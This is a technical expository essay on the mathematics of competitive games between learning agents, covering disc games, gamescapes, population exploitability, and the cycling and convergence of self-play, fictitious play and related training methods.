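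On tables from nine games, the full method predicted the right winner in 95% to 99% of pairings, compared with 71% to 93% for Elo. The gain over methods that also model cycles was smaller, at most five percentage points over mElo. Little of the improvement can have come from the new ratings, because the researchers switched off the rating part in the 67 of 81 sampled tables where a single cycle ran through every player.

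These ratings are extremely sensitive to upsets. If one result in the ladder of 100 agents changes so that the bottom agent narrowly beats the top one, the averages barely change, so the split in Theorem 1 still gives nearly the same ranking. But the upset creates a cycle that runs down the whole ladder and back to the top, so all 100 agents must have the same ordinal rating.

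## What is proved: the geometry of a population of agents

A rating gives each agent one number, and no set of ratings can describe a cycle. Two numbers per agent are enough for rock-paper-scissors and for much longer cycles. In the disc game, the standard cyclic example of Balduzzi and colleagues, every agent is a point in a disc and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals r_v r_w sin θ, where r_v and r_w are the two agents' distances from the centre and θ is the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. It ties with agents in its own direction or the opposite one. For a given winning or losing angle, the margin grows with each agent's distance from the centre.

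If rock, scissors and paper lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius r, then rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each by r² sin 120° ≈ 0.866r². A radius of about 1.07 gives the usual payoffs of 1 and −1.

The matrix printed beside this formula in the 2019 paper has the opposite sign. The paper also places its three agents 0.866ε from the centre and lists their payoffs as ε², but the formula gives 0.65ε². Both errors are harmless, since changing the sign only reverses the direction of every cycle and changing the constant only rescales the margins.

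The payoff is linear in each agent's position, so a mixture of agents gets the same results as a single agent at their average position. The average position over the whole disc is the centre, which ties with every agent, so every agent's average payoff is zero. This makes the game cyclic in the 2019 paper's sense. The centre is also the equilibrium. In a disc of radius R, an agent at distance r from the centre loses by rR to its worst opponent, which is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise.

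### Gamescapes

Most games have no built-in coordinates, so Balduzzi and colleagues construct a shape from the payoff table. Each row lists one agent's results against the population, and they treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per opponent. The gamescape is the set of all weighted averages of these points. It contains every profile of results that mixtures of the agents can produce.

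For rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with corners (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). It contains the point (0, 0, 0), the profile of the equal mixture. In any gamescape, the equilibria are the points with no negative coordinate. In an additive game, the rows differ only by a constant, so the gamescape is a line segment and there is only one direction in which to improve.

The previous section showed that a second copy of scissors distorts the ratings, but the gamescape remains a triangle. The new row is identical to an old one, so it adds no corner. The new column is also identical to an old one, so each point gains only a repeated coordinate, and removing it gives the original triangle. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that a new agent adds no corner and only a redundant coordinate if its results against every possible opponent match those of some mixture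 of the old agents.

The size of the shape, however, can change. Repeating the scissors coordinate stretches the triangle and raises its area from 2.60 to 3.35, so a larger area is not by itself evidence of new behaviour.

The result requires the new agents to match mixtures of the old ones against every possible opponent. In the appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues state it under a weaker condition, that the new agents match these mixtures against the existing population, and under that condition it can fail. Suppose the population is a single agent and two newcomers both tie with it, but one newcomer beats the other. Both newcomers are redundant under the weaker condition, yet adding them expands the gamescape from a point to a triangle. The published proof uses the stronger condition, so the version in the main text holds.

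### Splitting a table into planes

A population of 40 agents has a gamescape in 40-dimensional space, which nobody can draw. The Schur decomposition finds flat pictures of it. It writes any antisymmetric table A as

A = QΛQᵀ,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one, and Λ is zero except for blocks along its diagonal of the form

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | λ |
| −λ | 0 |

Each block uses two columns of Q, which give every agent two coordinates. Scaling these coordinates by the square root of λ makes the block's contribution to the payoff exactly v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Every payoff table is therefore a sum of disc games, each in its own plane. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) extends the construction from tables to payoff functions.

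The rank of a table is the number of independent rows it has. For an antisymmetric table, the rank is twice the number of non-zero blocks, so it is always even. A table of three agents therefore has a rank of at most 2, so any contest between three agents is a single disc game, whether or not it contains a cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a gamescape fits into a space whose dimension is the rank, though it may need one dimension fewer. For example, an additive game and rock-paper-scissors both have rank 2, but the additive game's gamescape is a line segment, while the gamescape of rock-paper-scissors is a triangle.

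*Principal Trade-off Analysis* interprets each plane as a trade-off between two attributes. It also allows removing the rating part of the table first and splitting only the cyclic part into planes. The attributes need to be named carefully, because rotating the axes within a plane changes no payoff, so the table alone can't show that one axis is, say, attack and the other defence.

The planes have a natural order, since each accounts for a share of the mean squared payoff proportional to λ². The two-dimensional pictures in the 2019 paper show the agents' positions in the first plane. They come from four artificial tables of 40 agents, each with a little random noise: one additive, one cyclic, one a blend of 65% additive and 35% cyclic, and one in which only the sign of a rating difference counts. The additive table appears as a line and the cyclic one as a near-circle. These pictures confirm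 that the method recovers structure built into a table. Supporting the paper's remark that many games have a low-dimensional structure in practice would require tables from real games.

The fourth kind of table also shows that rank is a poor measure of strategic complexity. Without the noise, it is a ladder of certain wins like the one in the previous section. This ladder is strategically simple, but its table has rank 40, so reproducing it exactly takes 20 planes. The first plane accounts for 83% of the mean squared payoff and places the agents along a half-circle. If the payoffs were rating differences instead of certain wins, a table with the same ranking of agents would have rank 2.

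### Long cycles in one plane

Balduzzi and colleagues claim that the longest strategic cycle in a game sets a lower bound on the dimension of its gamescape. In their example, a cycle of n agents has rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even. A cycle of 40 agents would then need 38 dimensions.

The calculation is right for the table they have in mind, in which each agent beats the next by the same margin and ties with everyone except its two neighbours, but it doesn't hold for cycles in general. If 40 agents are placed 9 degrees apart on a circle in the disc game, each beats the next and the last beats the first, so they form a cycle of length 40, yet the table has rank 2. The two tables differ in the pairings between agents that aren't neighbours. In the disc game, each agent beats the 19 ahead of it, ties with the one opposite and loses to the 19 behind. Bertrand and colleagues use the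 same arrangement as their basic example of a cyclic game, and the near-circle in the 2019 paper's pictures seems to be another case of it.

A single plane can't produce every pattern of wins and losses. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (2021) shows that, when there are no ties, a table of rank 2 can produce a pattern exactly when, for every agent, there are no cycles among the agents it beats and none among the agents it loses to. In the disc game, all the agents that a given agent beats lie within half a turn of each other, so they can be ranked by angle and can't form a cycle.

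The smallest pattern that breaks this rule is a cycle of three agents plus a fourth that beats all three or loses to all three. The four-option version of rock-paper-scissors from the earlier sections is an example. Its longest cycle has length 3 and its rank is 4, so it needs two planes, while the cycle of 40 fits in one.

Sorting by angle also explains the result of Bertrand and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, that a single disc game is either cycle-free or fully cyclic. Which of the two it is depends on whether the centre lies inside the agents' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

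- If the centre is outside the hull, all the agents fit within less than half a turn. Their order by angle is a ranking, and there are no cycles. Agents on a straight line that misses the centre are one example, and their game is additive.
- If the centre is inside, no gap between neighbouring directions is as large as half a turn. Going round the circle, each agent beats the next until the last beats the first.

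Bertrand and colleagues set aside the case where the centre lies exactly on the edge of the hull. The second half of the result also needs an exception for agents that share a direction. For example, rock, paper and two copies of scissors surround the centre, but the two copies tie, so no cycle passes through all four agents.

They also prove that at most one of a table's planes is cycle-free. In a cycle-free plane, one can rotate the axes until every agent has a positive second coordinate. If two planes were cycle-free, each would give a list of positive coordinates, and multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products would give a positive number. But coordinate lists from different planes are perpendicular, so that sum must be zero.

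The ladder of 40 agents is an extreme case. In its first plane the agents lie on a half-circle and there are no cycles. In each of the other 19 planes they wind all the way round the centre, although the game itself has no cycles.

### Comparing two populations

When no single agent is best, Balduzzi and colleagues compare populations. They define a game in which one player chooses any mixture of agents from population P and the other chooses any mixture from population Q. The relative population performance v(P, Q) is the value of this game, which is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee.

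In an additive game, only the best agent in each population matters, and the performance is the difference between their ratings. The 2019 paper gives the same formula for every monotonic game, but this omits σ. The payoff in a monotonic game is σ(f(v) − f(w)), so the performance is σ applied to the difference between the best ratings. For example, if the best agents' ratings differ by 2.20 in log-odds, the stronger one wins 90% of the time, and the performance on the scale P − 1/2 is 0.40, not 2.20.

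The most useful property is that if every mixture available to population P is also available to population Q, then P can't beat Q, and Q does at least as well as P against any third population. The proof is that a player with Q can copy whatever a player with P would do.

Performance can miss real differences between populations, so Balduzzi and colleagues add a second measure. Effective diversity is

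d(P) = Σ p_i p_j max(φ(i, j), 0),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents and p is the population's Nash equilibrium (the most evenly spread one, if there are several). It adds up how heavily the agents in the equilibrium beat one another.

The table gives the results for two sets of rock, paper and scissors in the disc game, one on a circle of radius 1/2 and one on a circle of radius 1.

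| | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of each win within the set | 0.217 | 0.866 |
| Performance against the other set | 0 | 0 |
| Effective diversity | 0.072 | 0.289 |
| Best result against an opponent who always plays the inner rock | 0.217 | 0.433 |

The performance is zero because either player can mix the three throws equally, which is equivalent to choosing the point at the centre. But the outer set wins twice as much as the inner one against a predictable opponent. Effective diversity does distinguish the sets, and is four times as high for the outer one.

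Effective diversity has odd properties of its own, though. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with wins worth 1, adding an agent that makes each throw a third of the time leaves the gamescape unchanged, because a mixture of the other agents can already do the same thing. But the most evenly spread equilibrium now gives each of the four agents probability 1/4, so effective diversity falls from 1/3 to 3/16.

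High effective diversity also doesn't mean that a population is hard to beat. In the four-option game, rock, paper and scissors alone have an effective diversity of 1/3, and the fourth option beats any mixture of them by 2/5. If the fourth option is added, nobody can beat the population, but its effective diversity falls to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the measure to be zero when one agent dominates, so it isn't enough by itself to judge how strong a population is.

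### What a table leaves out

All of these quantities come from a finite table, which may be missing part of a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish the table's gamescape from the full game's gamescape, which has a coordinate for every possible agent. Nobody can compute the full gamescape for neural networks. The table's rank is only a lower bound on the full game's rank, because adding agents may reveal new planes and never removes existing ones.

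Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover every hidden dimension. They compare the task to exploration in reinforcement learning, but they don't prove the claim or estimate how long it would take.

Population exploitability instead measures a population's strength against the full game, as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members achieves. With only rock and paper, for example, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses 1/3 on average to either paper or scissors. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure under this name, but the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) notes that it is essentially the same as an earlier measure of regret.

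### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Adding an agent to a population never raises its population exploitability, because all the old mixtures remain available. Several training methods favour adding agents that enlarge the gamescape, and Balduzzi and colleagues recast learning in games as enlarging the gamescape. However, Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability.

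Their counterexample gives the first player three extra throws, written with a prime, each of which beats the ordinary throw of the same name. The second player has only rock, paper and scissors. The first player's population so far consists of scissors, rock′ and paper′, and there are two candidates to join it:

| First player's agent | vs rock | vs paper | vs scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
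| rock′ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| paper′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| candidate 1: scissors′ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| candidate 2: half rock, half rock′ | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

The second player's population so far contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two, but not scissors. Against these opponents, scissors′ gets the same results as ordinary scissors, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged. Candidate 2 scores 1/2, −1 and −1/4, a set of scores that no mixture of the existing agents can produce. A method that tries to enlarge the gamescape would therefore choose candidate 2.

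That would be a mistake. Against an opponent who can also play scissors, a player with the three existing agents can guarantee an average of 0.2 by playing scissors and rock′ two fifths of the time each and paper′ one fifth. Candidate 2 never does better than rock′ in any column, so adding it leaves the guarantee at 0.2. Adding scissors′ raises the guarantee to 1/3, which the player gets by playing the three primed throws equally often. Population exploitability, averaged over the two players, drops from 0.40 to 0.33 with scissors′ and stays at 0.40 with candidate 2.

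This game isn't symmetric, but Yao and colleagues also give a symmetric example, and rock-paper-scissors provides an even smaller one. If a population contains only rock, adding an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each lowers population exploitability from 1 to zero. The gamescape is still a single point, because the new agent ties with rock. Adding scissors instead turns the gamescape into a line segment but lowers population exploitability only to 1/3.

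The trouble comes from treating the policy hull and the gamescape as the same shape. The policy hull, as Yao and colleagues call it, is the set of mixtures of agents, and the gamescape is the set of those mixtures' results against particular opponents. The 2019 paper's result about nested populations is correct, but it concerns the policy hull. Two quite different agents can have the same results, as scissors and scissors′ do until the opponent plays scissors. In the disc game the distinction hardly matters, because an agent's results against two opponents that don't lie in the same or opposite directions determine its position. That may be why the pictures make growing the gamescape look safer than it is.

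Yao and colleagues propose enlarging the policy hull instead. They prove that if one population's policy hull contains another's, the first has a population exploitability no higher than the second's. But enlarging the hull may leave population exploitability unchanged. For example, adding an agent that resigns every game would usually enlarge the hull without lowering exploitability.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compared a new training method with the one from Yao and colleagues, which rewards agents for lying outside the policy hull. With equal budgets, the new method reached lower population exploitability across the games tested. Adding a diversity reward to the new method helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent. Diversity seems useful for generating candidates, but a separate criterion is needed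 to select the ones that strengthen the population.

Balduzzi and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because they want more than an equilibrium. Playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a tie on average, but it may win very little against a weak opponent. They imagine changing a game so that players can force a tie at any time. Finding an equilibrium then becomes trivial, although all the original strategies and counter-strategies remain to be discovered. Population exploitability would be zero from the start, so it would give no reason to look for them. The outer set of rock, paper and scissors is better than the inner one in exactly this respect.

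So population exploitability is the wrong measure for someone who wants to exploit weak players. But a larger gamescape doesn't guarantee that a population exploits them better either. A new agent helps only if it outscores every existing member against at least one opponent or mixture of opponents. Candidate 2 fails this test, because rock′ does at least as well against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues say they have no interest in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways", but such agents also enlarge the gamescape.

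### Equilibria between single networks

A population has zero exploitability only if some mixture of its members is an equilibrium of the full game. It would be simpler to have one network that is an equilibrium by itself. Gidel and colleagues examined when this is possible, and there is no general guarantee. The classical minimax theorem for continuous games requires the payoff to be concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, but the payoff is usually neither as a function of network weights. Rock-paper-scissors has no unbeatable network if each network can make only one fixed throw, as the first section showed.

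Gidel and colleagues get further by looking at what the networks represent. A network that turns random noise into moves represents a probability distribution over moves. Averaging the weights of two such networks may give nonsense, but averaging their distributions gives a genuine mixture of the two players, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution. From here the proof has three steps:

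1. If the sets of things that the networks can represent are compact, an equilibrium exists once each player may use mixtures or averages of them.
2. A finite mixture comes within ε of this equilibrium, and the number of networks it needs grows roughly as 1/ε².
3. One larger network can imitate the mixture to a close approximation, and its size grows in proportion to the number of small networks it replaces.

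The theorem that follows applies to opponents of limited size. For networks with p parameters, there is a pair in which neither player can lose by more than about ε to an opponent with roughly ε√p parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs about ten billion parameters to hold every opponent with 1,000 parameters to an advantage of 0.01. If ε√p is less than 1, the theorem gives no guarantee.

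For networks that represent distributions, the proof also requires ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and a single random input. Gidel and colleagues think other kinds of unit would work too, but they leave the case of several random inputs open. The theorem also shows only that a suitable pair exists, not that training will find it.

They therefore ran a small experiment on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Their version had three battlefields and smoothed payoffs, and each player was a single network with 16 random inputs. The proof does not cover this setup. Over 40 runs, the networks became harder to exploit during training. They learned to avoid both splitting troops evenly and putting them all on one battlefield, since an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields beats either strategy.

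In the symmetric games of the 2019 paper, a network that is nearly safe against much smaller opponents may still lose badly to one of its own size, and W contains all the networks of that size. Unless the architecture includes an unbeatable agent, such as the centre of the disc or the rock-paper-scissors player that makes each throw a third of the time, only a mixture of several networks can reduce exploitability to zero.

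## What is proved: how self-play moves in an antisymmetric game

The results so far describe games between fixed agents, but the claim that self-play fails where cycles are strong is about agents that learn. When an agent learns by following gradients, the derivatives of φ determine how it moves, and antisymmetry restricts those derivatives.

Self-play fixes the opponent w at the agent's current weights and moves v in the direction in which φ(v, w) rises fastest. This direction is

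g(v) = ∇_v φ(v, w) at w = v,

and a step of size η takes the agent from v to v + ηg(v). The order of operations matters. Setting w = v first would give φ(v, v), which is zero for every agent, so its derivative is zero too.

### A part that climbs and a part that turns

The Jacobian of g is the matrix J that describes how the direction changes as the agent moves. The weights v enter g twice, as the learner and as the opponent, so J has two terms:

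J = H + M, where H_ij = ∂²φ/∂v_i∂v_j and M_ij = ∂²φ/∂v_i∂w_j, both at w = v.

H is a Hessian (a matrix of second derivatives in one set of variables), so it is symmetric. M is antisymmetric, which follows from differentiating both sides of φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v) with respect to v_i and w_j and then setting w = v. The left side gives M_ij, and the right side gives −M_ji because its arguments are swapped. Cebra and Strang (2022) derive both blocks this way in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*.

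H describes how the payoff against a fixed opponent curves, as in any optimisation problem. M contributes only turning, because u·Mu = 0 for every displacement u, which means Mu is always at right angles to u. Suppose g is zero at some agent and u is a small displacement from it. In continuous time, the squared length of u changes at the rate 2u·Hu, which does not depend on M. If the payoff curves downwards in every direction, the agent returns to the point where g is zero, perhaps in a spiral. If H is zero, the agent circles that point at a constant distance.

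In an additive game, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), no term contains both v and w. M is therefore zero, and self-play is plain gradient ascent on the rating f. In a monotonic game, φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)), the chain rule gives

M_ij = −σ″(0) · ∂f/∂v_i · ∂f/∂v_j.

Swapping i and j leaves this unchanged, but M must change sign, so M is zero here as well. The direction is g = σ′(0)∇f, which is again the direction in which the rating increases fastest.

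So a cyclic part in the decomposition need not make self-play go in circles. When the payoff is P − 1/2, the Elo model has a cyclic part, but self-play still raises the agent's rating, exactly as it does when the payoff is the log-odds. This is also true without gradients, because in a monotonic game any agent that beats the current one has a higher rating.

Self-play also keeps the learning signal strong in these games. Under the Elo model, the win probability P rises at a rate of P(1 − P) per unit of log-odds. The rate is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only 0.0099 against an opponent the agent already beats 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues give this as the reason to prefer self-play to training against a fixed opponent.

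### Round the disc

In the disc game, φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, so g(v) = (v₂, −v₁), which is v rotated a quarter turn clockwise. The payoff is linear in v, so H is zero and J has only a turning part.

If self-play starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the next agent is (1, −0.1), which beats the first by 0.1. Each step turns the agent's direction by 5.7 degrees and multiplies its distance from the centre by √1.01, or about 1.005.

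| Step | Total turn | Distance from centre | Payoff against predecessor | Payoff against first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 1.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 91.4° | 1.083 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 182.7° | 1.173 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 48 | 274.1° | 1.270 | 0.16 | −1.27 |
| 64 | 365.5° | 1.375 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Each agent beats its predecessor, and the margin grows at each step. But at step 32 the agent has gone more than half a turn around the disc, so it loses to the first agent, as do all its successors up to step 63. Every agent's average payoff over the disc is zero, so the agents never improve by the ratings of Theorem 1.

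A researcher who tested each agent only against recent versions would see nothing wrong. Among the agents from step 0 to step 31, each beats every earlier one, and every later agent beats the 31 before it.

The outward drift makes the agent more exploitable. In a disc of radius 2, an agent's exploitability is twice its distance from the centre, so it starts at 2 and rises with every step. Step 140 would take the agent outside the disc. If the training method then moves it back to the nearest point of the disc, it circles the rim from then on with an exploitability of 4, the highest in the game. In a disc of radius 1, the first agent is already on the rim, so later agents circle the rim without drifting outward.

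The rim also shows that M = 0 does not guarantee progress. On a rim of radius 1, a single angle θ describes each agent, and the payoff is sin(θ_w − θ_v). M is therefore a single number, and antisymmetry forces it to be zero. Yet g(θ) = −1 everywhere, so the agent keeps moving clockwise forever. Each small step beats the agent's previous position, but after a full turn the agent is back where it began.

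An oracle that finds exact best responses goes round the rim faster. From a point on the rim, the best response is the rim agent a quarter turn clockwise, so the fourth response is the starting agent again. Best-response cycles can be much longer in large random games. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that in a zero-sum game with n options per player and independent random payoffs, the longest cycle typically has length of order √n. But their zero-sum games are not symmetric, and the class they call antisymmetric is not zero-sum, so their results for these two classes don't apply directly to self-play as defined here.

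### Smaller steps and averages

If the steps become infinitely small, the drift disappears. The direction g(v) is always perpendicular to v, so the agent stays at a constant distance from the centre and follows a closed circle. With finite steps, however small, the agent still drifts outward. A full turn takes about 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance by about e^(πη), which is a 37% increase for η = 0.1 and 3% for η = 0.01.

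Lazarsfeld and colleagues review results showing that learning over mixtures of a finite list of options behaves similarly. In continuous time, the standard algorithms conserve a quantity called energy, which is closely related to how much the best fixed strategy would have won against all past versions. In discrete time, the energy never falls. Bailey and Piliouras showed in 2018 that, with constant step sizes, these algorithms move away from any equilibrium that uses every option and towards the boundary, where some options have probability zero. Later work found formally chaotic behaviour in symmetric zero-sum games.

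A mixture of the agents can be much less exploitable than any one of them. In the disc game, a player who picks at random among the agents from steps 0 to 62, roughly one full turn, gets the same results as a single agent at their average position. That position is 0.06 from the centre. In a disc of radius 2, the mixture's exploitability is 0.12, compared with at least 2 for every agent in it.

The general theory of such averages uses regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have won than the learner did against the same opponents. In self-play the learner ties with itself every round, so its regret is the most that a fixed strategy would have won in total against all its versions. Dividing this by the number of rounds gives the exploitability of the average mixture. The average therefore converges to equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Gradient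 methods achieve this if their steps shrink at a suitable rate.

Self-play can cycle without its average being an equilibrium. Suppose rock beats scissors by 1, scissors beats paper by 0.5 and paper beats rock by 0.2. Self-play with exact best responses goes through the three throws in turn, so its average is a third of each. The equilibrium is about 29% rock, 59% paper and 12% scissors. The average has an exploitability of 0.27, which is rock's expected win against it, and further rounds do not reduce this. The equal mixture is the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors only because the three margins are equal.

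### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, picks the option in each round that would have won the most in total against all past choices, not just the latest one. It goes through the same cycle as self-play but can stay longer on each option, which lets it find unequal mixtures.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose the player starts with rock and keeps its current throw whenever two are tied for best. It plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. After K runs, the number of rounds is 1 + 3K(K − 1)/2, and the best fixed throw would have won K points against the throws played so far. Its winnings therefore grow like the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, the average mixture has an exploitability of 0.0067, although each individual throw has an exploitability of 1.

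If the player instead switches throws at every tie, the runs eventually last three rounds each, and the best fixed throw never gets more than one point ahead.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also describe how hard it has been to prove a good rate in general. Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges on average in every zero-sum game, with regret at most of order T^(1 − 1/(2n − 2)) after T rounds with n options. With ten options, this bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 only after about 10^36 rounds, ignoring constants. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that regret is of order √T, which would reduce this to about 10,000 rounds. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it works only if ties are broken to slow convergence, and its payoff table is the identity matrix, which is not antisymmetric.

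Their own two theorems cover a family of symmetric games that generalise rock-paper-scissors. Three or more options are arranged in a ring, and each option beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with everything else. The winning margins can be any positive numbers. Both players start from the same mixture of options and use the same algorithm, as in self-play.

- Fictitious play has regret of order √T from any starting mixture and with any rule for ties.
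- Gradient descent with a constant step size has regret of order √T from almost every starting mixture, provided the step is large enough.

The gradient method adds up what each option would have earned against all past versions, multiplies the totals by the step size η, and plays the mixture closest to the result. When η is large, the closest mixture is usually a single option, and the method becomes almost the same as fictitious play. The proof therefore needs a large step, although the usual advice is to keep steps small.

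The step size η must exceed 1/γ, where γ is the smallest difference between any two options' payoffs against the starting mixture. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if that mixture is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the three throws earn −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so γ is 0.1 and η must exceed 10. The theorem as printed requires η to exceed only the smaller of 1/γ and a second threshold, but the lemma behind it requires η to exceed 1/γ, so the theorem should presumably say the larger.

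Both theorems are about averages, while the current strategy keeps cycling. They also leave out most symmetric games. The four-option version of rock-paper-scissors is not a ring, and neither are 40 agents evenly spaced round the disc, since each agent beats 19 others. For gradient descent with smaller constant steps, the researchers prove that play eventually stays on the boundary, but it is not known whether regret is still of order √T.

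### Making the last agent converge

Two standard corrections stop the drift without averaging. The extragradient method takes a trial step from v to v′ = v + ηg(v), then goes back to v and takes the real step in the direction g(v′). In the disc game, this amounts to training against the opponent one step ahead. The squared distance from the centre is then multiplied by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴

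at each step. With η = 0.1 the distance shrinks by 0.5% per step, where plain self-play increases it by 0.5%, and it halves in about 140 steps.

The optimistic method avoids the extra gradient calculation by moving in the direction 2g(v_t) − g(v_{t−1}), which is the current gradient plus its latest change. In the disc game it also shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step. For mixtures over a finite list of options, Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite proofs from 2013 onwards that optimistic algorithms can make the last strategy converge in zero-sum games, not only the average.

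A third remedy changes the game. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, choose among AI agents by treating people's preferences as a symmetric zero-sum game. They subtract a penalty Ω from each player's payoff, so the game becomes

φ(v, w) − Ω(v) + Ω(w).

The penalty is an additive game with the rating −Ω. It does not change M, and it adds downward curvature to H. If Ω is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, their game has a unique equilibrium.

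With Ω(v) = λ|v|²/2 in the disc game, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². Setting λ = η gives the same factor as extragradient. Unlike the other two methods, the penalty generally moves the equilibrium. It doesn't in the disc game, but only because the penalty is smallest at the centre, where the equilibrium is.

### Games behind a network

In these examples the learner adjusts its position or mixture directly, whereas a neural network adjusts weights that determine the mixture. *Hidden* bilinear games add this extra step to the simple game. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) defines the payoff as F(θ)ᵀ U G(ω), where U is an ordinary payoff table and the smooth functions F and G turn the players' weights, θ and ω, into strategies.

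*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses the case of two options per player. The players, with parameters θ and ω, choose their first option with probabilities f(θ) and g(ω), which equal p and q at equilibrium. In continuous time, θ moves in proportion to ∇f·(g − q) and ω in proportion to ∇g·(f − p), with constants of proportionality of opposite sign. From suitable starting points, the players keep circling the equilibrium without settling on it.

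The players can also stop in the wrong place, because neither moves if ∇f and ∇g are both zero, even if f is far from p and g is far from q. These are the spurious equilibria of the title. A ReLU network can reach this state if all the relevant units output zero. A sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero, but at a probability of 0.999 it is about 0.001, so learning nearly stops.

Self-play in a symmetric game needs at least three options to cycle, because one of two options always beats or ties with the other. The two-option case therefore does not describe it. The 2021 paper simulates rock-paper-scissors with strategies computed through sigmoids and finds that they keep returning close to where they started, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

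The Jacobian shows why a network does not remove the problem. In self-play both players use the same function F and U is antisymmetric, so

M = DFᵀ U DF,

where DF is the matrix of derivatives of F. H is a sum of the second derivatives of F, each multiplied by an entry of UF(θ). The network's curvature can therefore add a climbing part even if the underlying game is purely cyclic. But at an equilibrium that uses every option, every entry of UF(θ) is zero, so H vanishes exactly there and only the turning is left. Plain gradient steps then push the agent away from the equilibrium, as at the centre of the disc, whenever the network can vary its mixture in more than one direction.

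### When the learning signal cancels

Setting w = v before differentiating makes the gradient vanish, and implementations of self-play can do this by accident. GRPO fails this way in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* when one group contains an output's rewards from both seats.

Each output k contains a strategy for both seats and earns a reward in each. The proof follows GRPO's calculation:

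1. The rewards come in pairs r_k and −r_k, so their mean is exactly zero.
2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation s. Output k therefore gets the scores r_k/s and −r_k/s.
3. Each score multiplies the same gradient, the one that makes output k more likely. The two contributions cancel.

The only term that remains is the one that keeps the model close to its starting point, and it contains no information about the game. This is true in every batch, not just on average, so more data does not help.

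The theorem does not apply if the two seats have separate copies of the model or separate groups. Rewards also don't cancel in this way if each seat's reward goes to a different output. The researchers avoided the problem by rewarding each pair of strategies for being close to equilibrium. After training on tables with two or three options per player, their model solved an average of 37% of unseen five-option games, up from 2%. Supervised training on the correct answers reached 61%.

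### Why similar agents rarely form cycles

H and M also determine how much cycling there is in a group of similar agents. Let z be the group's average position. Cebra and Strang expand the payoff around z and find, up to second order, that

φ(x, y) ≈ r(x) − r(y) + (x − z)ᵀ M (y − z).

Here r is a local rating with slope g(z) and curvature H. The only term that can produce cycles is a product of two small displacements, while the rating difference includes terms with only one small displacement. So as the group becomes more concentrated, the cyclic part shrinks faster than the rating part, unless g(z) is zero.

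The disc game shows both cases. Suppose a large group of agents has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. If the group is centred on (1, 0), the payoff is close to a rating difference, and the cyclic part is only about 1% of the mean squared payoff. If it is centred on the middle of the disc, the cyclic part is 100%, however tightly the agents cluster. So although the disc game has no rating part, any group that covers a small area away from the centre looks like a hierarchy. This is why the first 32 agents on the self-play path formed a perfect ranking.

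Cebra and Strang (2024) prove in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that the probability of having no strategic cycle approaches 1 as the group concentrates around a point where g is not zero. If g is zero there, cycles can survive, and the cyclic share of the mean squared payoff depends on the two parts of the Jacobian. When H is −h times the identity matrix in two dimensions, M turns at rate m, and the group is equally spread in both directions, this share is m²/(h² + m²). If h and m are equal, it is one half at any scale.

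They tested the theory by simulating evolution. Three of the games were small, and each agent in them was a single probability. The cyclic share fell to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to about 1% in the stag hunt. In chicken, a game about who swerves first, it rose and then fell to about 10%. Making mutations ten times larger kept the share near 40%, because the population could no longer concentrate. In random games with four traits, a population that began as perfectly cyclic ended at 6%.

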